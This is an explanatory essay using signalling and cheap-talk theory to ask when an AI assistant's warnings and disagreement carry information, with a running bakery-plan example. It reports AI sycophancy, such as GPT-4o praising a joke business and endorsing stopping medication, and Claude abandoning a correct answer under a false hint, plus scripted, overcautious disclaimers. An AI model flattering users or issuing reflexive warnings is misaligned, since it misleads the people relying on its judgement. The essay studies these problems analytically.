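# Can an AI's Warnings and Disagreement Be Credible When They Cost It Nothing?

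## Why does it matter that an AI's warning costs it nothing?

Signalling theory, which is used in both economics and biology, studies how a receiver can learn from a sender's messages. The sender knows something, and the receiver decides what to do after hearing the message. Because the two may want different things, the receiver needs a reason to believe the message. That reason is often cost, since people give weight to a warning when the person giving it had something to lose. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are now senders too when they review plans, check reasoning and warn of risks, but giving a warning costs them no more than giving praise.

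Suppose a user shows an AI a business plan for a small bakery, including rent, prices and expected sales, and asks for an opinion. The AI replies that the plan will probably fail.

Now suppose an employee of a bakery chain says the same thing to the director who drew up the plan. The director may take it badly, and the employee may miss a promotion or lose the job. Many people in that position say nothing. An article on the British military site Wavell Room (2025) describes junior personnel who leave inconvenient facts out of a briefing for fear of seeming negative or obstructive, and staff officers who, perhaps without noticing, stress the evidence for the course their commander already prefers. Because speaking up is risky, the director can infer that an employee who does so is probably fairly sure of what they are saying.

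The AI's user cannot reason that way, because the AI has no job to lose. Economists call its reply cheap talk, meaning a message that the sender loses nothing by sending, that binds no one, and that the receiver cannot verify on hearing it. For example, nobody can check a forecast about a bakery that hasn't opened. Cheap talk can still be credible, or worth believing, if the sender is more likely to send it when it is true than when it is false. Whether the AI's warning meets that standard depends on what produced it.

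### Five explanations for two replies

Pushback is any reply in which an AI disagrees with a user, objects to a plan or warns of a risk. The warning about the bakery is sincere pushback if it is based on the model's own estimate of the plan and the model would not have given it if that estimate had been different. It is scripted caution if the topic alone triggered it, whatever the risk in this case. It could also be performed disagreement, an objection that makes the model look independent but isn't based on any estimate. If the AI had praised the plan, the user would face a similar doubt, because the praise could be sincere agreement or sycophancy, which means fitting an answer to what the user seems to want rather than to the evidence.

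Scripted caution is easiest to see in disclaimers. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI answers on finance and medicine, notes that the same standard disclaimers recur across many types of response, so readers may stop noticing them or even take them for a sign of honesty. Developers train models to favour safety so that they don't give dangerous advice, and *Position: The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) argues that this training can go too far on health questions. Scripted disclaimers can still track danger to some extent. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that models interpreting medical images added disclaimers more often in high-risk cases than in low-risk ones. On written medical questions, however, disclaimers came with 14 per cent of answers about symptoms and treatment, but only 4 per cent of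 answers about emergencies and 2.5 per cent of those about medication safety and drug interactions.

The evidence on performed disagreement is less direct and comes mostly from attempts to reduce sycophancy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that interventions meant to stop models yielding to unsupported pressure often made them worse at revising an answer when the user offered real evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar pattern across models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted an answer from a credible source far less often (27 per cent against 98). This is stubbornness more than performed disagreement, but the user sees an AI that stands firm in both cases.

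A well-known case of sycophancy resembles the bakery example. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of its extravagant praise. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* describes one in which ChatGPT said a gag business idea, selling "shit on a stick", was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists both this episode and a report that the model endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

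Training on ratings explains much of this. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the developer has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The April update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the ratings, and OpenAI thought these had probably amplified the shift towards agreeable answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains the general mechanism behind this effect in such training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any answer a score *r*. In the idealised case, training then multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where β is the strength of the training, and rescales the probabilities to add up to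 1. Agreement with a user's mistake therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have, on average, a larger multiplier than correcting ones. To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia took prompts in which a user voiced a false belief, generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. On prompts where the correcting answers scored higher, picking answers by the same scores made sycophancy rarer.

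### What makes a reply sincere

A person is sincere when they say what they believe, but whether a language model believes anything is disputed. The definition of sincere pushback therefore uses a counterfactual. A warning about the bakery can be tested by halving the rent and doubling the confirmed orders, so that the model's estimate of the plan improves. If the warning disappears, it depended on the estimate; if it stays, it more likely came from the topic or a habit of objecting. Praise can be tested by making the figures worse, keeping the user just as enthusiastic, and checking whether the model still praises the plan.

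This requires a way to measure the model's estimate separately from its reply. Researchers usually use the model's answer to a neutral question that gives no hint of what the user thinks. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) did this with arithmetic and simple facts. They kept only the items on which the model knew the right answer, then added a user's claim that was sometimes true and sometimes false. They counted agreement with a false claim as sycophantic and agreement with a true one as genuine. This method is adequate for 18 − 12 but works badly for the bakery, partly because nobody yet knows whether the plan is good. It also counts agreement as genuine when a model that agrees with everyone happens to agree with someone who is right, though that agreement is not sincere under the counterfactual definition.

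Some evidence suggests that models carry an internal estimate that their replies can contradict. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examined twelve models with publicly available weights. In each, many of the same attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) carried a signal of falsehood both when the model judged an isolated statement and when a user pressed it to agree. Switching off the shared heads in one small model, Gemma-2-2B, raised sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 per cent but changed factual accuracy only from 69 to 70 per cent. Pandey makes no claim about intent. The result also concerns plain facts, and the signal may be less clear for a forecast about a bakery.

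An AI that changes its answer is not necessarily being insincere. Suppose the user responds to the warning with "I have run two bakeries at a profit", and the AI becomes more hopeful. *BASIL* (Atwell and colleagues, 2025) points out that prompts meant to induce sycophancy may contain valid evidence, so changing the answer may be rational. "I am really proud of this plan" contains no such evidence. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) classes a response as sycophantic when it meets three conditions: the user gives a cue, the response moves towards it, and the move makes the response less grounded in evidence, for instance by dropping a needed correction. Under this rule, an AI can be warm about the bakery, and even agree with its owner, without being sycophantic.

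### Does "sycophancy" imply a motive?

Some researchers object to calling language models sycophantic. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, trace the word from the informers of ancient Athens to the modern flatterer and argue that a sycophant has always acted for a purpose, whereas a language model has no advantage to seek. They would call the model complacent, meaning that it lets claims stand because its training data, reward signals and design favour agreement. They also worry that people who think of the model as a flatterer may try to teach it not to flatter and leave the developer's choice of rewards unchanged. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, make a similar point about the word's history. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, add that calling an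 output sycophantic is already a judgement about how the model should have answered.

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that recent work mostly treats sycophancy as a pattern in outputs, without assuming intent. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify. Benchmark results also depend on the behaviour tested. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark built on factual rebuttals and the least sycophantic on another built on social validation.

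If the motive reading is right and a model agrees in order to please, it should agree less when the user cannot see the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this on four frontier models by telling each one either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent factual grader would. They checked separately that the models understood the difference. A user's false claim shifted the answers towards the error by a similar amount in both conditions. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that the models give an unsupported assertion too much weight as information.

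That favours Germani and Spitale on motive, at least for multiple-choice facts. It may not extend to the bakery, because the same experimenters found no consistent sign that inflated praise of a user's work shares a mechanism with factual deference. "Complacent" also fits poorly here, because it describes letting things pass, and a model that urges someone to put $30,000 into a joke has done more than that. The choice of word makes little difference to the person holding the business plan, because praise that would have come anyway is worthless as evidence whether or not anything behind it wanted to please.

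### What the warning is worth

How far an AI's warning should move the user depends partly on how often the AI also warns about good plans. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 plans people show it are bad. An AI given to scripted caution warns about 90 per cent of the bad plans and 80 per cent of the good ones, so it gives 18 correct warnings and 64 false alarms. Of the 82 users who hear a warning, 18 have a bad plan, so a warning should raise a user's estimate of the risk from 20 per cent to about 22. A more discerning AI also warns about 90 per cent of the bad plans but only 10 per cent of the good ones. It gives 18 correct warnings and 8 false alarms, so its warning should raise the estimate to about 69 per cent.

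The likelihood ratio measures this difference. It is how often a sender gives a message when the message is true, divided by how often the sender gives it when it is false. If the ratio is 1, the message gives the receiver no reason to change their estimate. The ratio is 90/80, or about 1.1, for the AI with the script and 90/10, or 9, for the discerning AI. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so a warning from the discerning AI changes odds of 1 to 4 into 9 to 4, or 9 chances in 13. The table adds two more senders, also with invented figures.

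| Sender | Warns about bad plans | Warns about good plans | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Risk after a warning | Risk after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with scripted caution | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 22% | 11% |
| Discerning AI | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% | 3% |
| Flattering AI | 20% | 5% | 4 | 50% | 17% |
| Employee afraid for the job | 40% | 2% | 20 | 83% | 13% |

A warning from the flatterer is stronger evidence than one from the AI with the script, because the flatterer warns rarely and mostly when a warning is warranted. Sincerity is also different from credibility. A model could report its estimate faithfully but judge bakeries so poorly that its ratio is near 1, while a script that happens to warn more often in dangerous cases has a ratio above 1.

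The calculation needs only two rates and a starting risk, not what the employee stood to lose by warning. The director was surely right to care about that loss, though, because it was evidence about the rates. The director has probably never counted the employee's false alarms, but can guess that someone who might lose a job over a warning will not give one lightly. The same fear also keeps the employee quiet about 60 per cent of the bad plans, which is why the employee's silence is little reassurance. An AI with nothing to fear could in principle warn about nearly all the bad plans. Something other than fear would then have to keep its false alarms down, and economists have studied whether anything can, using equilibrium models of talk.

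An AI user has no such basis for guessing the rates but may well guess anyway. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, calls traits such as fluency, helpfulness and apparent disinterest "honest non-signals". The system really has these traits, but they don't mean what they would in a person, because a person needs effort to show them. People discount an advertiser's boasts because they can see how little effort the boasts take and what the advertiser wants. With a chatbot, users can't easily see how little effort these traits take, and no obvious motive makes them suspicious. Maynard offers this as a hypothesis that still needs direct tests.

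In *Honest Non-Signals*, the education researcher Mishra (2026) applies the idea to an AI that backs down. Mishra showed Claude an altered version of the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles normally look unequal. In this version one circle really was larger, and Claude said so. When Mishra asked whether it wasn't the Ebbinghaus illusion, Claude apologised and said the circles were equal. If a person backed down like this, it would suggest they had reconsidered. Mishra attributes Claude's reply to its training text, in which apologies often follow challenges, but Claude may also have treated the user's false hint as stronger evidence than it was.

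Bluntness can mislead in the same way. An AI that says "This will probably fail" sounds like a colleague who took a risk to say it. A user who hears it that way assumes the AI has the employee's false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, when the true rate could be 80 per cent.

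## When does signalling theory allow free talk to be believed?

The bakery example doesn't explain why a sender with nothing to lose would keep its false alarms down to 10 per cent. Signalling theory looks for the explanation in an equilibrium, which is a pair of rules, one for what the sender says in each situation and one for how the receiver responds, such that neither side would gain by changing its own rule alone. The receiver learns something if the sender's rule gives different messages in different situations. The best-known early examples involved signals that used up a lot of the sender's resources. Using up resources is not itself what kept those signals honest, although most biologists thought it was for many years. This matters for an AI whose words are free.

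### Education and the peacock's tail

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones. A productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. Education doesn't raise anyone's output in this example, but *y* units cost an unproductive person *y* and a productive person only *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as money. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units is productive, and so pays them 2 and everyone else 1. A productive worker who gets 1.5 units ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without the education. An unproductive worker who did the same would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so they are better off skipping it and taking 1. The employer's belief is therefore correct, and nobody has a reason to act differently. Any threshold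 between 1 and 2 would also separate the two groups.

The signal works because its cost differs between the two groups. If education cost everyone *y*/2, everyone would get 1.5 units of it, and if it cost everyone *y*, nobody would. In both cases, the employer would learn nothing. The expense can also leave everyone worse off. If half the applicants are productive and the employer can't tell which ones, everyone earns the average of 1.5, which is more than the productive workers keep after paying for their education.

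Two years later the biologist Amotz Zahavi gave a similar account of the peacock's tail in *Mate Selection* (1975). Bright plumes make a male easier for predators to see, and long ones may make it harder for him to escape. Zahavi argued that only the best males can bear this handicap, so a peahen who picks a male with a spectacular tail picks one that has passed a test. An equally good male without the handicap would be better for her, but she would have trouble recognising him.

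Zahavi later turned this into a general law, the handicap principle, and wrote that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace how this controversial hypothesis entered the textbooks. The turning point came in 1990, when the biologist Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he presented as a vindication of Zahavi. In Grafen's model, males signal their quality honestly because signalling a little more reduces a weak male's fitness more than a strong one's. Penn and Számadó point out that this differs from Zahavi's idea because it requires costs to differ between males, as they do between workers in Spence's example, and gives no advantage to waste.

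### The cost of deviation

In Spence's example, the unproductive workers pay nothing. They don't pose as productive because doing so would cost them 1.5. This is the cost of deviation, which is what a sender would lose by sending a false message. It can be high even when honest messages are free.

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, show this with a deliberately extreme case. Let *q* be an animal's true quality and *s* the quality it signals. The cost of the signal is

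D(*q*, *s*) = 0 if *s* ≤ *q*, and infinite if *s* > *q*.

If animals lose nothing by signalling any quality up to their own but die if they signal a higher one, and each wants others to think well of it, then each will signal exactly its true quality. The receivers learn every animal's quality, and no animal loses anything by signalling. A biologist who measured only the losses these animals actually suffer would find none, and might wrongly conclude that nothing was keeping them honest.

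Lachmann and colleagues prove that a smooth cost curve, which is more realistic than a jump from nothing to death, can give almost the same result. At the honest signal, the extra cost of claiming slightly more has to match the extra benefit of being believed. This condition fixes the curve's slope at that point but barely restricts its height. If the curve stays low and then bends sharply upwards around the honest signal, honest senders incur almost no cost.

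A later model makes the separation exact. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, consider cases such as a nestling that begs its parent for food. Write *z* for the food the chick gets, *ẑ* for the amount that it suits the parent to give a chick in that condition, and *B*(*z*) for the chick's benefit from the food. On its own, *B* would lead the chick to ask for too much. The model therefore adds a term *T* for everything else that changes when the chick begs for more or less, and works out what *T* must look like near *ẑ* for honesty to be stable:

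*T* = *D* − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)², with *ε* > 0.

Adding this to *B*, and ignoring higher-order terms, gives the chick a fitness of *B*(*ẑ*) + *D* − *ε*(*z* − *ẑ*)². The last term is zero when the chick asks for *ẑ* and negative otherwise, so the chick does best by asking for the amount that it suits the parent to give. *D* is the effect that honest begging itself has on the chick's fitness. It raises or lowers the whole curve without moving the peak, so it doesn't affect honesty. *D* can be negative (a costly signal), zero, or positive, in which case begging would benefit the chick even if the parent didn't respond.

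Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, build on this result and propose replacing the handicap principle with signalling trade-off theory. On their account, a signal is honest when senders face different trade-offs, so that a weak sender loses more than it gains by exaggerating, while honest signalling benefits the sender. They also argue that the evidence never fitted the handicap principle well. The peacock's train, its most famous example, does not seem to hinder movement, and males with longer trains can take off faster than those with shorter ones.

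Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) don't think the older theory needs replacing. They hold that the same general theory explains both costly and effectively cost-free signals, and that the crucial difference is how a trait started out before it became a signal. Both sides accept that a signal can be honest and nearly free, so the dispute is partly about how much of the older theory to keep. A more serious limit, which the 2023 paper acknowledges, is that proving an honest equilibrium exists doesn't show that senders and receivers will reach it. They may settle into one that is partly or wholly dishonest.

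In other cases, honest senders do have to accept some harm or risk. Lachmann and colleagues give the example of chicks begging for food when the main drawback is that begging may attract predators. The risk is the same for hungry and well-fed chicks, so exaggerating carries no extra penalty. Begging can still be honest because food is worth more to a hungry chick, but the hungry chick has to take the risk.

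The bakery employee is in much the same position. Suppose the employee loses goodwill worth 3 by warning the director, whether the plan is good or bad. Stopping a bad plan is worth 5 to the employee, who keeps a job at a solvent company, and stopping a good plan is worth 1, because the employee looks prudent. The employee then gains 2 by warning about a bad plan and loses 2 by warning about a good one, so the employee warns only about bad plans. Without the loss of goodwill, the employee would gain by warning about both, and a warning would no longer distinguish bad plans from good ones.

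Free warnings may still be worth something in some cases. Even if an AI loses nothing by giving an honest warning, a false one may be worse for it, or at least less likely. For a trained model, "worse" would have to mean something like a lower reward in training.

### When receivers can check

Receivers can punish a false signal even when producing it carries no penalty. Lachmann and colleagues compare the peacock with the male sparrow, whose black bib serves as a badge of fighting ability (a classic example, though a disputed one). A large bib takes almost no resources to grow, but other sparrows can test it by coming closer or, at worst, starting a fight, and they attack birds whose badges overstate their strength. A peahen can't do the same, because the genetic quality she wants shows up only by chance and much later, in the health and fertility of her offspring, too late to punish the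 father.

Lachmann and colleagues predict from this comparison that animals and people will use free signals when the interests of sender and receiver coincide, or when their interests conflict but the receiver can verify the claim. Otherwise, they predict, signals will have to be costly. Among people, they expect costly signals in one-off encounters, for qualities that nobody can verify, and wherever the gain from a successful lie exceeds the likely punishment.

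Human language depends on penalties that listeners impose. Saying "two" takes no more effort than saying "one", and Lachmann and colleagues show why attaching a penalty to each word would not keep speakers honest. Someone might ask a relative for food by naming an item (goat, rabbit or apple) and a number. A penalty on "two" large enough to stop a person who needs one goat from asking for two would also stop a person who needs two apples from asking for them. The penalty has to depend on the whole sentence and on whether it is true, so only people who hear and understand the sentence can impose it.

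Listeners punish falsehoods that hurt them and help the speaker. In another of the paper's examples, a dealer sells a car that gets 20 miles per gallon. A buyer who was promised 30 will be angry on finding out and may sue or tell other people, while a buyer who was told 10 will probably do nothing, though both statements were equally false. A false alarm about a business can also hurt the listener, but the harm is a missed opportunity that the listener never sees.

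Receivers who impose penalties also make mistakes. If sparrows often misread each other's bibs, honest birds get into damaging fights. Similarly, an honest adviser gets punished when a client mistakes bad luck for bad advice. If a forecaster accurately gives each of many plans a 30 per cent chance of failing, about three in ten will fail, and some of those clients will feel misled. Both sides therefore gain from precise messages when receivers impose the penalties.

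One part of the bakery warning, "You have left out the cost of flour", is like the bib because the user can check it in a minute. The other part, "This will probably fail", is more like the peacock's genes because the result takes a year or more to arrive and depends partly on luck. If the user believes the warning and drops the plan, they never find out whether it would have failed, so a sender could give false warnings of this kind for a long time without anyone noticing.

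### How much a biased adviser can convey

When interests coincide completely, talk can work even if nobody can check it. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture notes on game theory, gives the example of villagers deciding whether to hunt. Each gains 1 if everyone hunts and nothing otherwise, and each has a private cost of hunting that may be slightly more than 1. Without talk, the only equilibrium is that nobody hunts, because each villager worries that another will stay at home. If the villagers can first say yes or no, those whose cost is at most 1 say yes, and everyone hunts if all the answers are yes. A villager with a higher cost gains nothing from a false yes, since they would stay at home anyway. With three villagers and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1.1, the hunt goes ahead about 75 per cent of the time.

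Shared interests make it possible for free talk to be believed, but they don't guarantee it. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender picks words at random and the receiver ignores them. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so talk can remain useless even between people who want exactly the same thing.

Most advisers agree with their clients on some things and not on others. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such an adviser, the sender, can convey to the client, the receiver. Suppose only the sender knows a plan's true risk of failure, *r*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an accurate estimate, *a*, so the receiver's loss is (*a* − *r*)². The sender wants the estimate to be too high by *b*, so the sender's loss is (*a* − *r* − *b*)². A small *b* describes an adviser who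 leans slightly towards caution.

If *b* is even slightly above zero, the receiver can't trust exact numbers. Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the receiver believes every figure. A sender who knows that the risk is 0.30 will then say 0.35. A receiver who expects this will subtract 0.05, which gives the sender a reason to say 0.40, and so on. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the risk falls in, as when an adviser says "low", "moderate" or "high".

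The widths of the intervals follow from a simple condition. At the cut between two neighbouring intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise a sender just to one side of the cut would switch. The receiver answers each message by estimating the midpoint of its interval. The sender's preferred estimate at the cut, which is the cut plus *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, and this makes each interval wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest interval has width *w*, then *N* intervals have a combined width of *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Because *w* has to be greater than zero, *N* messages are possible only if

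2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 0.05, three messages give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so the sender can use at most three. The lowest interval is about 0.13 wide, the next 0.33 and the highest 0.53. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several values of *b*. Its last column gives the share of the receiver's expected squared error that the messages remove.

| Sender's bias *b* | Messages | Cuts between them | Error removed |
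|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

Free talk can therefore convey a lot if the sender's bias is small, but nothing once the bias reaches 0.25. A sender who wants the risk to sound high can convey low risks more precisely than high ones. At *b* = 0.05, "low" means a risk below 0.13, but "high" covers everything from 0.47 to certain failure. Reassurance from an over-cautious adviser is more informative than alarm, because the adviser would have preferred to give the alarm.

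The pattern is reversed for a flatterer. In Dean's notes, when the sender prefers a lower estimate than the receiver does, and the bias is the same size, the cuts come at about 0.53 and 0.87. The flatterer then praises every plan with a risk below 0.53 and gives the gravest warning only when the risk is above 0.87. This fits the earlier finding that a warning from the flattering AI was stronger evidence than one from the AI with a script.

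The model is an imperfect guide to AI because it assumes that the receiver knows *b* and that the sender anticipates how the receiver will discount the message. A user seldom knows how biased an assistant is, or even in which direction, since the same assistant may recite warnings about medicine and flatter a business plan. The second assumption matters because information is lost only when the sender adjusts to the discount. If an AI simply added 0.05 to every estimate, a user who knew this could subtract 0.05 and recover the exact figure. Training could conceivably produce that adjustment over time, if developers reward answers that influence users and users learn to discount mild ones, but Crawford and Sobel's result doesn't establish that it does.

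### Lying costs and repeated dealings

People are often more honest than the cheap-talk model predicts, partly because lying usually costs them something. An auditor may catch them, faking figures takes work, and experiments suggest that many people dislike the act of lying itself. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model and makes it grow faster as the lie gets bigger. If the cost is very high, the sender comes close to telling the truth. As it falls towards zero, claims become extremely inflated and many different senders make the same ones.

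In between, almost every sender exaggerates, yet the receiver isn't systematically fooled. Senders with low risks to report each choose a different inflated figure, so the receiver can work back to the truth. Senders with high risks are limited by the top of the scale, so many of them send the same strongest messages. A candid sender is misunderstood in this equilibrium because the receiver marks every statement down. Someone who reports a risk of 0.4 as 0.4 leaves the receiver believing that it is lower. Kartik's example is a stockbroker's analyst whose firm has business with the company under review and whose clients have learned to discount a recommendation to buy. Users who are accustomed to assistants that warn about everything could discount a plain-spoken AI's warnings in the same way.

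The prospect of future dealings can keep a sender honest even when lying carries no direct penalty. Silk, Kaldor and Boyd (2000), in *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, modelled animals that meet repeatedly and showed that nearly cost-free signals can stay honest even when the animals' interests differ. Suppose a lie gains the sender 5 today but ends the receiver's trust, which is worth 1 to the sender at each later meeting. If there is always a 90 per cent chance of another meeting, the sender can expect nine more, so lying gains 5 and loses 9. If the chance is 80 per cent, the sender can expect only four more, so lying leaves it better off by 1.

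This also explains why Spence's job applicants needed a costly signal. Most people look for work too rarely for employers to learn whether they are honest, and Spence remarks that signalling costs take the place of the reputation that people who are in the market more often can build. How far reputation can make an AI's warnings credible depends on whether users ever learn how those warnings turned out.

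### A signal that lost its cost

Lachmann and colleagues argue that a penalty imposed by receivers has another advantage, which is that senders can't get rid of it. If honesty depends on a signal being hard to produce, every sender gains by finding an easier way to produce it, and a good enough shortcut can make the signal uninformative. Something very similar has recently happened to job applications.

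Before ChatGPT, a cover letter that engaged with the details of a job showed that the applicant had put effort into applying. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to such letters on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between 2021 and 2024. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each one fitted the job, and click records to measure how long each applicant spent reading the post and writing.

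Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Among hired workers, each extra point on the scale was associated with a rise of about 1.7 percentage points in the chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Applicants spent an average of only about a minute and a half on each application, but this was enough to make the signal informative because conscientious workers were more willing to spend that time.

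By the spring of 2024, the same improvement in a proposal was worth only about $15, and among hired workers the score no longer predicted how well the job went. The time a worker spent on the proposal still predicted this almost as well as before, but employers can't see that time. They used to infer it from the text, which no longer reflected it. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, against 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and among them higher scores went with less time spent. Scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much about a worker from them.

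The remaining $15 suggests that some employers were still paying for a quality that was no longer informative. The evidence for this is not conclusive, because Galdin and Silbert can observe job outcomes only for hired workers, and the later sample is fairly small.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than 5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from the months around the launch of the AI cover-letter tool in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer got in touch fell by 52 per cent. The fall appeared within a month and was larger among employers who had hired for such work before. It also affected letters written without the tool, although the tool produced only about 17 per cent of all letters. Employers couldn't tell which letters the tool had produced,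 so applicants who wrote their own lost much of the benefit of doing so. A sincere warning from an AI has the same problem if the user can't tell it from a scripted one.

Other studies find smaller or more mixed effects. In experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues, reported by Columbia Business School, generative AI made evaluators 4 to 9 per cent worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones. *Labor market signals (2026)* finds that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that have little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued good human-written letters more, but this helps only recruiters who can recognise such letters.

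The effect on who gets hired is less certain. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information, and found that employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall rate of hiring or of completed jobs. They regard this result as preliminary, and the total could stay the same even if different people got the work.

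Galdin and Silbert did find that employers had begun to rely on other evidence. The correlation between being contacted and the site's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews, rose by 22 per cent. A work history is harder to fake than a letter, but it favours established workers over newcomers. It may also be a poor replacement for the letter, because they estimate that everything else employers could see about a worker, including reputation, accounted for only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability.

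## Who, if anyone, pays when an AI says something false?

A freelancer who oversells a skill may get a bad review, and a bakery employee who raises a false alarm loses the director's goodwill. In both cases, the speaker bears the loss. When an AI gives a warning, it is harder to say who the speaker is. A program writes the words, a training process made them likely, and a company sells the result. Each could count as the speaker, and a false message has different consequences for each.

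The running model is the program that answers the user. Its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, don't change during the conversation. Nothing happens to it whether it wrongly condemns the bakery, wrongly approves it or objects for good reasons. Developers do retire models, but not as a penalty for particular answers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

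Training comes closer to penalizing false answers, because it makes low-rated answers rarer. The model doesn't have to foresee a penalty for this to work, just as a sparrow doesn't have to understand why other birds attack an exaggerated badge. But training can only affect the warning a user gets if similar answers were rated before the conversation started. A user who dislikes the warning can click thumbs-down, which may affect a later version of the model. Most users would click within minutes, though, and it takes a year or more to learn what happens to the bakery, so the click can much more easily penalize a warning for being unwelcome than for being false.

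Only the developer has money, a legal identity and a reputation to protect. A false reassurance can bring bad publicity or a lawsuit. A false warning rarely harms the developer, because hardly anyone finds out it was false. An honest objection may drive away customers the developer needs. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, says that commercial success lets the company do research on frontier models and influence the rest of the industry.

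| Possible sender | False warning | False reassurance | Honest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running model | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training process | A lower reward if raters dislike it or spot the error | Often a higher reward, unless a rater spots the error | A lower reward if raters prefer agreement, a higher one if the developer rewards pushback |
| Developer | Some annoyed users | Usually nothing, occasionally a scandal or a legal claim | Perhaps lower ratings and fewer returning users |

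### Disagreement that survives training

The best argument that an AI is penalized for disagreeing is based on its training. If raters prefer agreement, training makes objections rarer, and any objection a user still sees was made despite that pressure. It resembles testimony against interest, which people tend to believe because it harms the person who gives it. The objection is presumably well supported, since training would have removed a weak one.

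The idealised account of training, in which each answer's probability grows by a factor of e^(β*r*), offers a way to check this. Suppose agreeing answers always score *d* more than objecting ones, whether the plan is good or bad. Training then multiplies the odds of an objection by

*k* = e^(−β*d*).

Before this training, a model might object to 90 per cent of bad plans and 30 per cent of good ones, which are odds of 9 to 1 and 3 to 7. If *k* is 1/9, the training lowers those odds to 1 to 1 and 1 to 21, so the model then objects to half the bad plans and about 5 per cent of the good ones. The table compares this with other kinds of reward of the same strength.

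| What training rewards | Objects to bad plans | Objects to good plans | Likelihood ratio of an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reply | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Agreement | 50% | 5% | 11 |
| Objection | 99% | 79% | 1.2 |
| The correct reply | 99% | 5% | 22 |

The argument holds in this example. A penalty that applies whether or not an objection is true still makes the remaining objections better evidence, because it removes a larger share of the poorly supported ones. But half the bad plans now pass without an objection. If a fifth of all plans are bad, the chance that a plan is bad when the model doesn't object rises from about 3 per cent to 12 per cent.

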